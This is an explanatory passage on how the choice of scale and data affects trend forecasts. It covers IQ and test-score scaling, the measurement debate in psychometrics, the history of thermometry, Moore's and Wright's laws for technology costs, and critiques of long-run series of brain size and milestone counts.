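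Test makers set the average IQ at 100 for each new test, so a rise over time shows up only when people take an old test or researchers score them against old norms. James Flynn made such comparisons in the 1980s and found that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, about three points a decade. Young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in 30 years on a test of abstract patterns. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

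Flynn doubted that intelligence had grown that much. A 20-point rise would increase the share of people above 140 on the old norms from 0.4% to about 9%, and he saw no sign of the cultural renaissance that so many brilliant people should have produced. The gains were also uneven, large on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared generations in five data sets and found that higher general ability alone could not explain the pattern of gains. At least part of the rise therefore reflects changes in how people handle particular kinds of question.

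Even the shape of the trend depends on the bell curve used to convert percentiles into IQ scores. A steady gain of three IQ points a decade slows down when measured in percentiles. The average person moves from the 50th percentile of the original sample to the 58th in the first decade, but only from the 79th to the 84th in the fifth.

### Do school pupils grow apart?

School tests raise the same problem over a few years of a child's life. Test publishers follow pupils from one grade to the next by linking easy and hard tests through questions that both grades answer. They hope to learn, among other things, whether the gap between strong and weak pupils widens with age.

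Whether pupils' scores appear to spread out or converge with age has varied with the scaling method. Louis Thurstone's method, from the 1920s, assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each grade, and scales built with it typically show scores spreading out as pupils get older. When American test publishers began switching to item response theory (IRT) in the 1980s, some of the new scales showed the spread shrinking, as if weaker pupils were catching up. Later comparisons found both patterns, depending on the test and the details of the method.

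This can happen without any change in the rankings. Suppose the middle 80% of first-graders score between 10 and 14, and the middle 80% of fifth-graders between 30 and 42. The spread triples, from 4 points to 12. On a logarithmic scale it stays the same, because the top of each range is 1.4 times the bottom. If every score x becomes −100/x, which also preserves order, the spread falls from 2.9 to 1.0.

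This matters for policy questions. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) used two national surveys that followed children over time to test how order-preserving transformations of test scores affect the reading gap between Black and white American children from kindergarten to third grade. Plausible transformations reversed the gap's growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. When the scale only had to preserve order, they found that the data allowed conclusions as different as a small gap that shrinks and a gap that is absent at first and then grows.

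*The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* ties test scores to an outcome outside the test. It replaces each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score eventually completed. On this scale, the Black-White gap at first seemed to grow rapidly, particularly in reading, but after correction for measurement error it was large and roughly constant. The new scale has an interpretable unit, but it measures what a score predicts about education, so scaling the same scores by later earnings could give a different trend.

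### Is ability a quantity?

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, questions whether ability has any spacing at all, although these examples might suggest that it has a true spacing which tests distort. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he accuses psychometrics, the field of psychological measurement, of assuming that abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption.

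An attribute has an order if people can rank its levels consistently. It is a quantity only if its levels also add up, as lengths do, so that one level can be exactly the sum of two others. Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but Michell points out that they can't explain what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability.

Larroulet Philippi notes in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that if an attribute is only ordinal, its relation to test scores can't be logarithmic or linear. Someone who suspects that scores are the logarithm of ability has therefore already assumed that ability is a quantity. Whether that assumption is true is a deeper problem than how scores convert to ability.

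A good fit to an IRT model does not satisfy Michell, partly because test builders usually throw out questions that fit badly. He also sees a paradox in how the models use error. If nobody guessed luckily or slipped up, each person would answer every question up to a certain difficulty correctly and fail all the harder ones, so the results would give only a ranking. In other sciences, removing error makes measurements more precise, but here it would remove the information about spacing. In an earlier reply to critics, Michell argued that claims to measure abilities with IRT depend entirely on the assumed distribution of these errors.

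The paradox is less troubling when variation in results is part of the ability. A chess player who beats an opponent 60% of the time has a real advantage, and the other 40% of games are not measurement errors. The odds of winning are close to what "good at chess" means, so a chess rating has a natural interpretation that a mathematics score lacks.

The mathematical answer to Michell's challenge is additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. It can test for additive structure using only comparisons of more and less. The table below gives invented success rates for three people on three questions.

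| | Question 1 (easy) | Question 2 | Question 3 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Bob | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Cal | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose each success rate depends only on the person's ability plus the question's easiness. Ann does better on question 2 than Bob does on question 1, so Ann's ability plus the easiness of question 2 exceeds Bob's ability plus the easiness of question 1. Bob does better on question 3 than Cal does on question 2, which gives a similar inequality. If we add the two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, we get that Ann should do better on question 3 than Cal does on question 1. But Ann's success rate is 30% and Cal's is 40%. So no additive scale can produce this table, whichever link function it uses, even though every question ranks the three people in the same order.

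Passing this test, called double cancellation, does not prove that something is a quantity, because the test is only the best-known of an endless series of such conditions. In 2008, Michell knew of worked-out tests only for double and triple cancellation. He also wanted psychological theories to predict the results in advance.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that the Rasch model is already a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement. All of its curves have the same steepness, so ability and difficulty make separate contributions that add up. In the two-parameter model, curves of different steepness cross, so one question can be harder than another for weak test-takers but easier for strong ones. Rasch's followers therefore prefer to remove questions that don't fit. Borsboom and Mellenbergh see no need, since an ability could be a real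 quantity even if it doesn't combine additively with difficulty on some questions.

They concede that fitting an IRT model tests whether an attribute is quantitative only together with other assumptions, such as a single underlying ability and a particular link function. In their view this is true of all scientific hypotheses, and researchers do often reject IRT models that fit poorly. This is a better defense of psychometrics as a science than of any particular growth curve, because a forecaster needs the scale's spacing to be right. When a model fits, the data may not show whether another link function would have fitted about as well.

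Other psychologists defend the scales as useful, and IQ scores and exam results do help predict later education and job performance. Michell replies that usefulness is not a good reason to believe a factual claim. Successful prediction is also weak evidence that a scale's units are equally spaced, because stretching a scale unevenly often barely changes its correlations. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have a correlation of 0.95 with their own logarithms. A test can therefore predict well even if its scale would turn exponential growth into a straight line.

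### How temperature got its scale

Optimists about psychological measurement often point to temperature. People could tell hotter from colder long before they had a reason to call two temperature differences equal. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains that a thermometer measures temperature through the expansion of a fluid, but an experimenter would already need to know the true temperature to check that the fluid expands evenly.

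Thermometers filled with different fluids also gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer 26, although all three matched at the freezing and boiling points of water. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. On his 80-degree scale, when the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, but De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and testing it required a thermometer already known to be accurate.

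In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed almost no theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers failed because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354°C and another 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C up to 340°C. This made air the most reliable choice, but it didn't prove that air expands evenly, because several kinds of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with one another.

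The theory of heat engines provided a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Sadi Carnot's theory in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* to define a degree by mechanical work. A unit of heat passing through an ideal engine would do the same work for each degree it fell, anywhere on the scale. In 1854, Thomson instead defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Today's Kelvin scale is based on this definition.

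The formulas that the NYU notes give for these two scales imply that the first is a logarithm of the second. For a small temperature difference dT, the work from a given amount of heat is proportional to dT on the 1848 scale and to dT/T on the 1854 scale. Adding up the small steps gives

T₁₈₄₈ = c + k·ln(T₁₈₅₄).

If an object's temperature grew exponentially in kelvins, it would rise linearly on the 1848 scale. Both scales rest on the physics of ideal engines rather than on mercury or air, and physicists adopted the newer one largely because it was more convenient and closely matched air thermometers. So even in thermometry, experiments alone did not decide whether a process was linear or exponential. Physicists did gain a known conversion between the scales and a set of laws that made either one useful for prediction.

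They still needed real instruments to measure temperature on the new scale. Experiments by James Joule and Thomson on how gases cool as they expand showed that the air thermometer was only about 0.4 degrees off at 300°C. Later researchers used air-thermometer readings to estimate a correction, recalibrated the thermometer and repeated the process. Chang argues that each round only needs to improve on the last. The process would be circular if each round had to prove the previous one correct.

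Michell responds to the comparison that success in measuring temperature doesn't show that everything with degrees is a quantity. He describes mathematical ability, for example, as a collection of different capacities, with no common substance to add up. Larroulet Philippi answers that such an ability would not even be ordinal, since each of two pupils can often solve problems that the other can't. Psychometricians can instead treat ability as a hypothetical cause of test performance and test whether precise predictions about it hold.

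Earthquakes offer a closer parallel than temperature, because they are also complex and hard to experiment on. Before 1935, scientists mostly rated them by their effects on people, buildings and the ground. Charles Richter instead defined magnitude by the largest swing an earthquake produced on a standard seismometer, corrected for distance. This definition could be tested, because measurements from different stations should give the same magnitude for the same earthquake, and the ratio between two earthquakes' recorded swings should not change with distance. Extending the scale beyond Southern California exposed problems, and fixing them led to better measures.

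The Lexile programme for reading ability allows similar tests. It calculates a text's difficulty from sentence length and word rarity, rather than only from readers' answers. Researchers can then check whether easy and hard texts give the same estimate of a reader's ability, and whether the ratio between two readers' odds of success stays constant as texts get harder. Larroulet Philippi does not claim that Lexile has succeeded in measuring reading ability, and regards programmes of this kind as exceptions. Critics complain that most psychometricians apply standard statistical models whatever the subject, with little exchange between measurement and theory.

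## Tests on past technologies

Production costs avoid much of this trouble, since money has a true zero and a change of currency doesn't alter the shape of a cost curve. Researchers also have cost records for dozens of technologies, enough to test curves with hindcasts. The product can still change, though. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same now as in 1950, but televisions have a better picture, which their price does not reflect.

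### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most of the hindcasting studies compare two formulas. Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, later chief executive of the chip maker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Forecasters now use the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. With x for cumulative production, this is a power law:

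cost = B·x^(−w)

If w is 0.33, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

Under Moore's law, costs fall on schedule whatever anyone does, but under Wright's law they fall because people make more of the product and presumably learn from doing so. A subsidy can therefore make costs fall sooner under Wright's law.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two laws and four related ones on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. Each series had yearly cost and production figures spanning 10 to 39 years. In the table, q is one year's production.

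| Law | Formula for cost | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | B·x^(−w) | Best, by a small margin |
| Wright, lagged one year | B·(x − q)^(−w) | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | B·e^(−mt) | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard (economies of scale) | B·q^(−s) | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | B·q^(−s)·(x − q)^(−w) | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | B·e^(−mt)·x^(−w) | Large, erratic errors |

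For each possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula to the logarithms of the costs before that year and forecast all the later years. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They dropped the Nordhaus formula because it forecast poorly, which left 37,745 errors for the other five. Many of these errors are correlated, since forecasts from neighbouring years use nearly the same data. They therefore fitted a model of the errors that allowed for this correlation and for some technologies being harder to predict than others.

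The square root of the error grew roughly in a straight line with the horizon. For a forecast h years ahead, with errors in base-10 logarithms, it was about

√|error| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025·h.

The paper's main figure, error growth of 2.5% a year, refers to this square root, not the cost. The typical error in cost is about 9% after one year, 50% after ten and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

Wright's law performed only slightly better than Moore's law. The errors of Moore's law grew faster with the forecast horizon, but the difference was only borderline significant at the 5% level. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so knowing which technology was being forecast would help a forecaster far more than choosing the right formula.

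The hindcasts overstate even the narrow lead of Wright's law. The law forecasts cost at a given level of cumulative production, and the hindcasts used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The comparison is good evidence that an exponential forecasts about as well as Wright's law. It doesn't show that an exponential beats every slower curve, because none of the six formulas is a straight line or a logarithmic curve in calendar time.

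### Why the two laws coincide

The Nordhaus formula includes both time and production, and it fitted past data well before failing on later data. Devendra Sahal had shown in 1979 why the two are so hard to separate. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, x = A·e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = B·e^(−m·ln(x/A)/g) = B·(x/A)^(−m/g).

If costs fall exponentially at rate m and production grows exponentially at rate g, costs also follow Wright's law with w = m/g. The exponential trend and Wright's law then both fit perfectly, and a longer series can help show which is right only if the growth rate of production changes. The same algebra applies to a logarithmic return on computing power.

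Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series, and that the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain that the match is so close because cumulative production is a running total, which one bad year barely changes. If production grows at an average rate g with random yearly variation, the variance of the total's growth rate is about tanh(g/2) times the variance of production's growth rate. At 10% growth a year, the standard deviation of the total's growth rate is less than a quarter of production's.

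A repeat of the comparison on 51 technologies fitted yearly changes in logged cost instead of levels. The Wright's law forecasts again used actual future production, but were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. In most cases, the two forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The few technologies with uneven production growth provide the best test. The table gives Lafond and colleagues' estimates for six technologies. "Variation" is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, and the last two columns show how much yearly variation in cost each law leaves unexplained.

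| Technology | Variation | w, measured | m/g | Left by Moore | Left by Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 0.016 | 0.235 | 0.247 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Transistors | 0.122 | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| Solar modules | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.196 | 0.382 | 0.411 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Wind turbines | 0.337 | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Laser diodes | 0.633 | 0.270 | 0.356 | 0.202 | 0.227 |

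Sahal's identity holds less closely towards the bottom, as expected, but neither law consistently fits better there. Wright's law fits titanium better, while Moore's law fits wind turbines and laser diodes better.

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters when production stops growing exponentially. Solar production had grown so fast that all the solar ever made equalled only about three years' output at the current rate. If output then stayed flat for ten years, that total would roughly quadruple, and Wright's law would predict a 42% fall in cost, compared with 70% under Moore's law.

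The hindcasts also do not show that production causes costs to fall, since cheaper products sell better and falling costs may be driving production. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. "Cumulative production" can also be ambiguous. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, points out that a forecast depends on whether different designs learn from one another and whether learning is local or global. If two designs learn nothing from each other, adding up their production overstates the experience behind each.

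### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took Moore's law and asked how wrong it was likely to be. They treated logged cost as a random walk with a steady trend, or drift, added:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the trend, which is negative for an improving technology, and n is a shock with standard deviation K. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a line and treated departures from it as temporary. Recent solar prices were above the line, so their forecast began with a sudden drop. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price.

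The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes. This average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, because everything in between cancels out. The forecast for h years ahead can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, adding h·K² to the expected squared error. The estimated trend is also slightly off, with variance K²/m, and projecting it for h years multiplies that by h². Together,

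expected squared error = K²·(h + h²/m).

The table gives the square root of the expression in brackets, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Yearly changes used (m) | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

When the forecast covers as long a period as the data, error in the estimated trend adds as much forecast error as all the new shocks combined. The forecaster also has to estimate K, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That doubles it when m is 5 but adds only 7% when m is 33.

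Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They mostly based each forecast on five yearly changes, so that even short series could yield many forecasts. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

Their correction was to let shocks carry over, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. In place of n, each change includes a new shock v and a share θ of the previous year's:

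yearly change = μ + v + θ·(last year's v)

At long horizons, and with plenty of past data, this multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 gives a factor of 1.9 and made the formula match the observed errors at nearly every horizon. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it produced this match, and direct estimates from the series averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may compensate for something else the model lacks, such as changing trends. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

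The tests suggest that exponential trends in cost are fairly stable. Forecasts improved as m rose to 16, the largest value in the main test. If trends had been changing quickly, adding older data would have started to make the forecasts worse. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to check. For computers, however, Farmer and Lafond cite long-run studies that found superexponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

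Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. K rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, from about 0.02 for milk to 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory chips.

### Solar prices and solar output

The price of solar modules fell from $1,910 per watt in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Over the same decades, the cost of US nuclear electricity doubled or tripled. Coal prices have shown no clear trend in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond estimated a trend of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from the last 33 yearly changes in solar prices. Extending the trend 17 years gives a median price in 2030 of 0.82·e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents per watt.

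How much confidence to place in that figure depends on which sources of error the forecaster includes.

| Sources of error included | 95% range for 2030 | Chance that the price is above its 2013 level |
|---|---|---|
| New shocks only | 4 to 50 cents | 0.3% |
| Also the error in the trend | 3 to 67 cents | 1.3% |
| Also shocks that carry over | 2 cents to $1.13 | 5% |

The last row gives Farmer and Lafond's forecast. The other two rows leave out parts of their formula, and all three have the same median. A least-squares line through the past prices would look equally convincing in every case.

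Solar output has been harder to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extension of past growth would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, though they warned that production seems to stray from exponential growth more than cost does. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), reports that solar panels supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours in 2024. That was 2% to 3% of the useful energy the world consumed, so reaching 20% by 2027 would have taken roughly eightfold growth in three years. But the International Energy Agency scenario that Farmer and Lafond contrasted with the trend looks too low. It had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, and they had already reached 6% in 2024.

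### S-curves on finished technologies

Output and adoption must level off eventually, so Wagenvoort tested S-curves instead of exponentials, using 120 technologies whose growth was largely complete. The best overall choice was a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, a lopsided relative of the logistic. If Y is the current level and L the ceiling, its proportional growth is

k·(1 − (Y/L)^β).

When β = 1, the curve is logistic. Wagenvoort found that a β of about 2/3 suited most technologies, which moves the inflection point from 50% of the ceiling to 46%. Once the data were rescaled for each technology's speed, starting date and ceiling, this one shape accounted for 93% of the variation.

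A close fit is weak evidence by itself, but Wagenvoort also ran hindcasts from the date each technology reached 5% of its eventual ceiling. The lopsided curve had a smaller median error than the logistic at every horizon. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve, did somewhat better at short horizons, but its forecasts were systematically too low. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), the paper based on this work, reports that forecasts from the 5% mark are typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

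That is surprising because a ceiling is normally hard to estimate from early data. In Wagenvoort's own simulations, ordinary fits still put the ceiling too low when 30% of the curve was visible. The hindcasts did better partly because they used data from other technologies. They started from the range of growth rates and noise seen across the whole collection and used a value of β estimated from the same 120 series, including their later years. Every technology in the collection had also reached at least 80% of its ceiling, so the tests contain no case in which growth had yet to slow.

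Solar power's growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, and the method's estimates of current output range from 0.3% to 14% of the eventual ceiling. The thesis gives a 90% probability that output in 2050 will be between 13 and 470 PWh a year. The paper narrows this to between 18 and 290 PWh, which is still a sixteenfold range.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. A new programme there will study how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve, alongside the energy transition.

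### Trends that broke

Averages over many technologies can hide abrupt changes in a few. Processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose exponentially for decades and then levelled off in the mid-2000s, when faster chips began to produce more heat than manufacturers could cheaply remove. Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) uses clock speed as an example of a poor proxy for progress, because its trend ended while others continued. Someone who extended the clock speed trend in 2003 could have been right that computers would keep improving but would have greatly overestimated future clock speeds.

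Their own measure, the working life of spacecraft sent to explore other worlds, may also have departed from its earlier trend. A single exponential fitted to all the missions has a doubling time of seven years, but for NASA missions since the early 1990s the doubling time is 17 years. Over a decade, the first rate implies a 2.7-fold gain and the second a 1.5-fold gain. Moore's and Wright's laws fit the full series almost equally well, and neither fit shows the slowdown.

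DNA sequencing costs departed from their trend in the opposite direction. They had been falling steadily, then fell much faster after 2007 as laboratories adopted new kinds of sequencing machine. In Farmer and Lafond's data, this series has by far the largest K, at 0.83. Their formula treats such a change in trend as noise, so it produces a very wide forecast instead of identifying the change. With 12 past changes in cost and that much noise, the typical error five years ahead is a factor of nine.

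Breaking a technology's cost into its components can help forecasters, as coal power shows. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) traced the costs of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. Average efficiency started below 3%, rose more than tenfold in 80 years, and then stayed at 32% to 34% for about half a century.

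A curve fitted to efficiency in 1950 could not have located that plateau reliably, but a physical calculation could have helped. The heat cycle in current plants has a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in boilers, turbines and other parts multiply this by about 0.7, giving 32%. The price of coal also limits how far the cost of electricity can fall. It has no downward trend, so even if plants became free to build, their electricity would still cost at least as much as the coal they burn. An exponential fitted to the total cost while construction was getting cheaper would have missed this floor.

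Farmer and Lafond argue that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible, since their hindcast errors already include the breaks in their data. This is a fair defence of the average error if their data contain a normal share of breaks, but it is less reassuring about any particular technology.

### Which technologies leave a record

About three-quarters of the 53 series used in the hindcasts are for chemicals and metals, and many of them come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series end just before the 1973 oil embargo, which raised the cost of making chemicals from oil. Hindcasts on those series therefore leave out the event most likely to have broken their trends.

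Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. They applied this test to each full series, including the years used to check the hindcasts. Suppose 100 technologies have no real trend, only yearly shocks of 10% for 15 years. About ten would pass the test by luck and would seem to improve by 4.5% a year on average. Hindcasts of those ten would look better than they should, because the lucky years that let them pass are also the years being forecast.

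Dropping flat series doesn't always make the results look better, though, because a cost that hardly changes is easy to predict. Refined cane sugar was among the 13, but it was one of the best-forecast products in Nagy and colleagues' study, which had no such filter.

The more serious gap is technologies that nobody recorded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excludes a product that failed after four years. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves and warn of a strong sample bias. They think the traditional figure of a 20% cost cut per doubling almost certainly reflects such bias in the early examples. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*, the economist William Nordhaus cites carbon capture as a technology that "won't even get off the ground" unless governments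 put a price on carbon. If it never does, later studies will have no cost curve for it.

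## Fits to long histories of brains, inventions and economies

There are no yearly records of brain size or world output from before modern times, so researchers reconstruct these series from fossils, history books and archaeological remains. The length of the series should help distinguish one curve from another, but the oldest data points are the scarcest and least reliable, and researchers have to choose which brains or inventions to include.

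### The largest brains

The palaeontologist Dale Russell argued in *Exponential Evolution* (1983) that the largest relative brain size among animals had grown exponentially over geological time. Larger bodies come with larger brains, so he corrected for body weight. With E for brain weight and P for body weight, relative brain size is the k in

E = k·P^(2/3).

Russell counted an animal with twice the k as twice as intelligent, which assumes a ratio scale.

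An earlier version of his series has 15 entries, each the highest k known for its date, with worms and insects set at 1. Eleven come from the last 75 million years of a 700-million-year record. The doubling times implied by the entries vary widely.

| Period | Relative brain size | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 700 to 35 million years ago | 1 to 40 | 125 million years |
| 35 to 5 million years ago | 40 to 136 | 17 million years |
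| 5 million to 250,000 years ago | 136 to 354 | 3.4 million years |

Russell plotted this version on two logarithmic axes, counting time back from the present, and read it as two straight lines meeting about 230 million years ago. A straight line on those axes is a power law in the time before the present, and if it rises toward the present, it reaches infinity today. To extend the trend 900,000 years ahead, he added 900,000 years to the age of every fossil. This moved the point where the line reaches infinity into the future and gave a projected human brain volume about three times the present one. Adding a constant to every date would not change the growth rate of a true exponential.

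The largest relative brain size so far can also rise over time when no lineage is evolving towards a larger brain. Suppose the logarithm of relative brain size follows a bell curve across species, with one standard deviation equal to a doubling. The largest of ten species will typically be about 3 times the average size, and the largest of a thousand about 9 times. *Children of time* makes the related argument that exponential growth in the diversity of life widened the range of mental abilities, and that this explains why high intelligence appeared so late. The maximum will also tend to rise if early animals started near the smallest workable brain size and their descendants' brain sizes drifted at random. Bogonovich (2011) proposed a quantitative test of this diffusion hypothesis in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*.

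Brain evolution looks less uniform across the whole family tree than among its record-holders. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) analysed 1,504 mammal species and found a trend towards larger relative brain size in only three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved 23 times faster than the mammalian background rate. Russell's line therefore joins lineages whose brains evolved at very different speeds.

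The correction for body size affects the results too. Biologists have long disagreed over whether the exponent should be about 0.67 or 0.75, and the choice changes the score of a five-tonne animal by 45% relative to that of a 50-kilogram one. Venditti and colleagues found that no single exponent works, because the relation between brain and body size curves even on logarithmic axes. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found the same curve across 4,679 species, from insects to whales. A straight line predicts a 12 kg brain for a sperm whale, and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The real brain weighs about 7.8 kg, which is well below the first prediction and slightly above the second.

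Even a perfect correction for body size might not measure intelligence. The usual index is the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain weight divided by the weight expected for its body. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives humans an EQ of 7 to 8 and the African elephant 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that the EQs of capuchin monkeys and gorillas don't match their cognitive abilities, a well-known problem for the index. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, absolute brain size predicts performance among primates better than relative size does. But absolute size would put elephants well above humans. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that neither measure is enough alone, because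 if two species have brains of equal size, the one with the smaller body should have more capacity to spare. For extinct animals, even brain volume is uncertain, and fossils don't show neuron density.

### Lists of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil charted the time between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, instead of measuring intelligence. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process. He expected this process to culminate in 2045 in a "singularity", when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

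When the time between each event and the next is plotted against how long ago the event happened, part of the pattern results from the choice of axes. If an event happened 1,000 years ago and the next one is also in the past, the gap between them cannot exceed 1,000 years. Every point must therefore lie on or below a diagonal line, and when the axes span about ten powers of ten, points scattered below that line can look like a trend.

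Choosing more events from recent times can produce the rest of the pattern. Suppose important events have always happened once every ten years, and a historian who knows the recent past best lists three from each tenfold stretch of time, such as 100 to 1,000 years ago.

| Years before the present | Events that happened | Events listed | Average gap between listed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 9 | 3 | 30 years |
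| 100 to 1,000 | 90 | 3 | 300 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 900 | 3 | 3,000 years |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 9,000 | 3 | 30,000 years |

These gaps form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even though nothing has sped up. A historian with the same habits in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking to zero in that year.

Kurzweil responded to the criticism that the milestones were chosen selectively by combining 15 lists from different sources, including encyclopedias and museums. This reduces the effect of one compiler's tastes but not of a bias the compilers share, and they may all have favored recent events because they were looking back from about the same date. Such a bias could produce the line on the chart, but so could real acceleration, and the chart can't show how much each contributes to the slope. Lists written in earlier centuries would provide a better test, as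 would setting a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates.

Modis, who had compiled much of the data that Kurzweil used, argued that the same kind of list follows an S-curve. He assumed that 28 milestones were equally important and defined importance as the complexity an event added multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap half as long must then have added twice as much complexity. The running total of complexity fitted a logistic curve with its halfway point close to the present, so Modis expected milestones to become rarer. However, a logistic curve fitted to growth that has not yet slowed tends to put the halfway point near the present. His complexity values are also just the reciprocals of the gaps. Applied to the steady history in the table, his measure would give each listed event ten times the complexity of an event in the row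 below.

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner used a much longer list of about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each period by world population and found, by contrast, that the rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. US patents per person peaked in 1915.

Much of the decline Huebner found comes from dividing by world population, which roughly quadrupled during the twentieth century. A constant number of innovations a year would therefore appear as a 75% fall. His figure may partly reflect how productive each person is, but a forecaster who wants to know how fast technology is changing needs the total. A one-volume history also has limited room for each decade, which holds down the count for busy periods. Kurzweil's lists and the history Huebner used both reflect editors'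 choices, which can push the trend either way.

### Population, output and infinity

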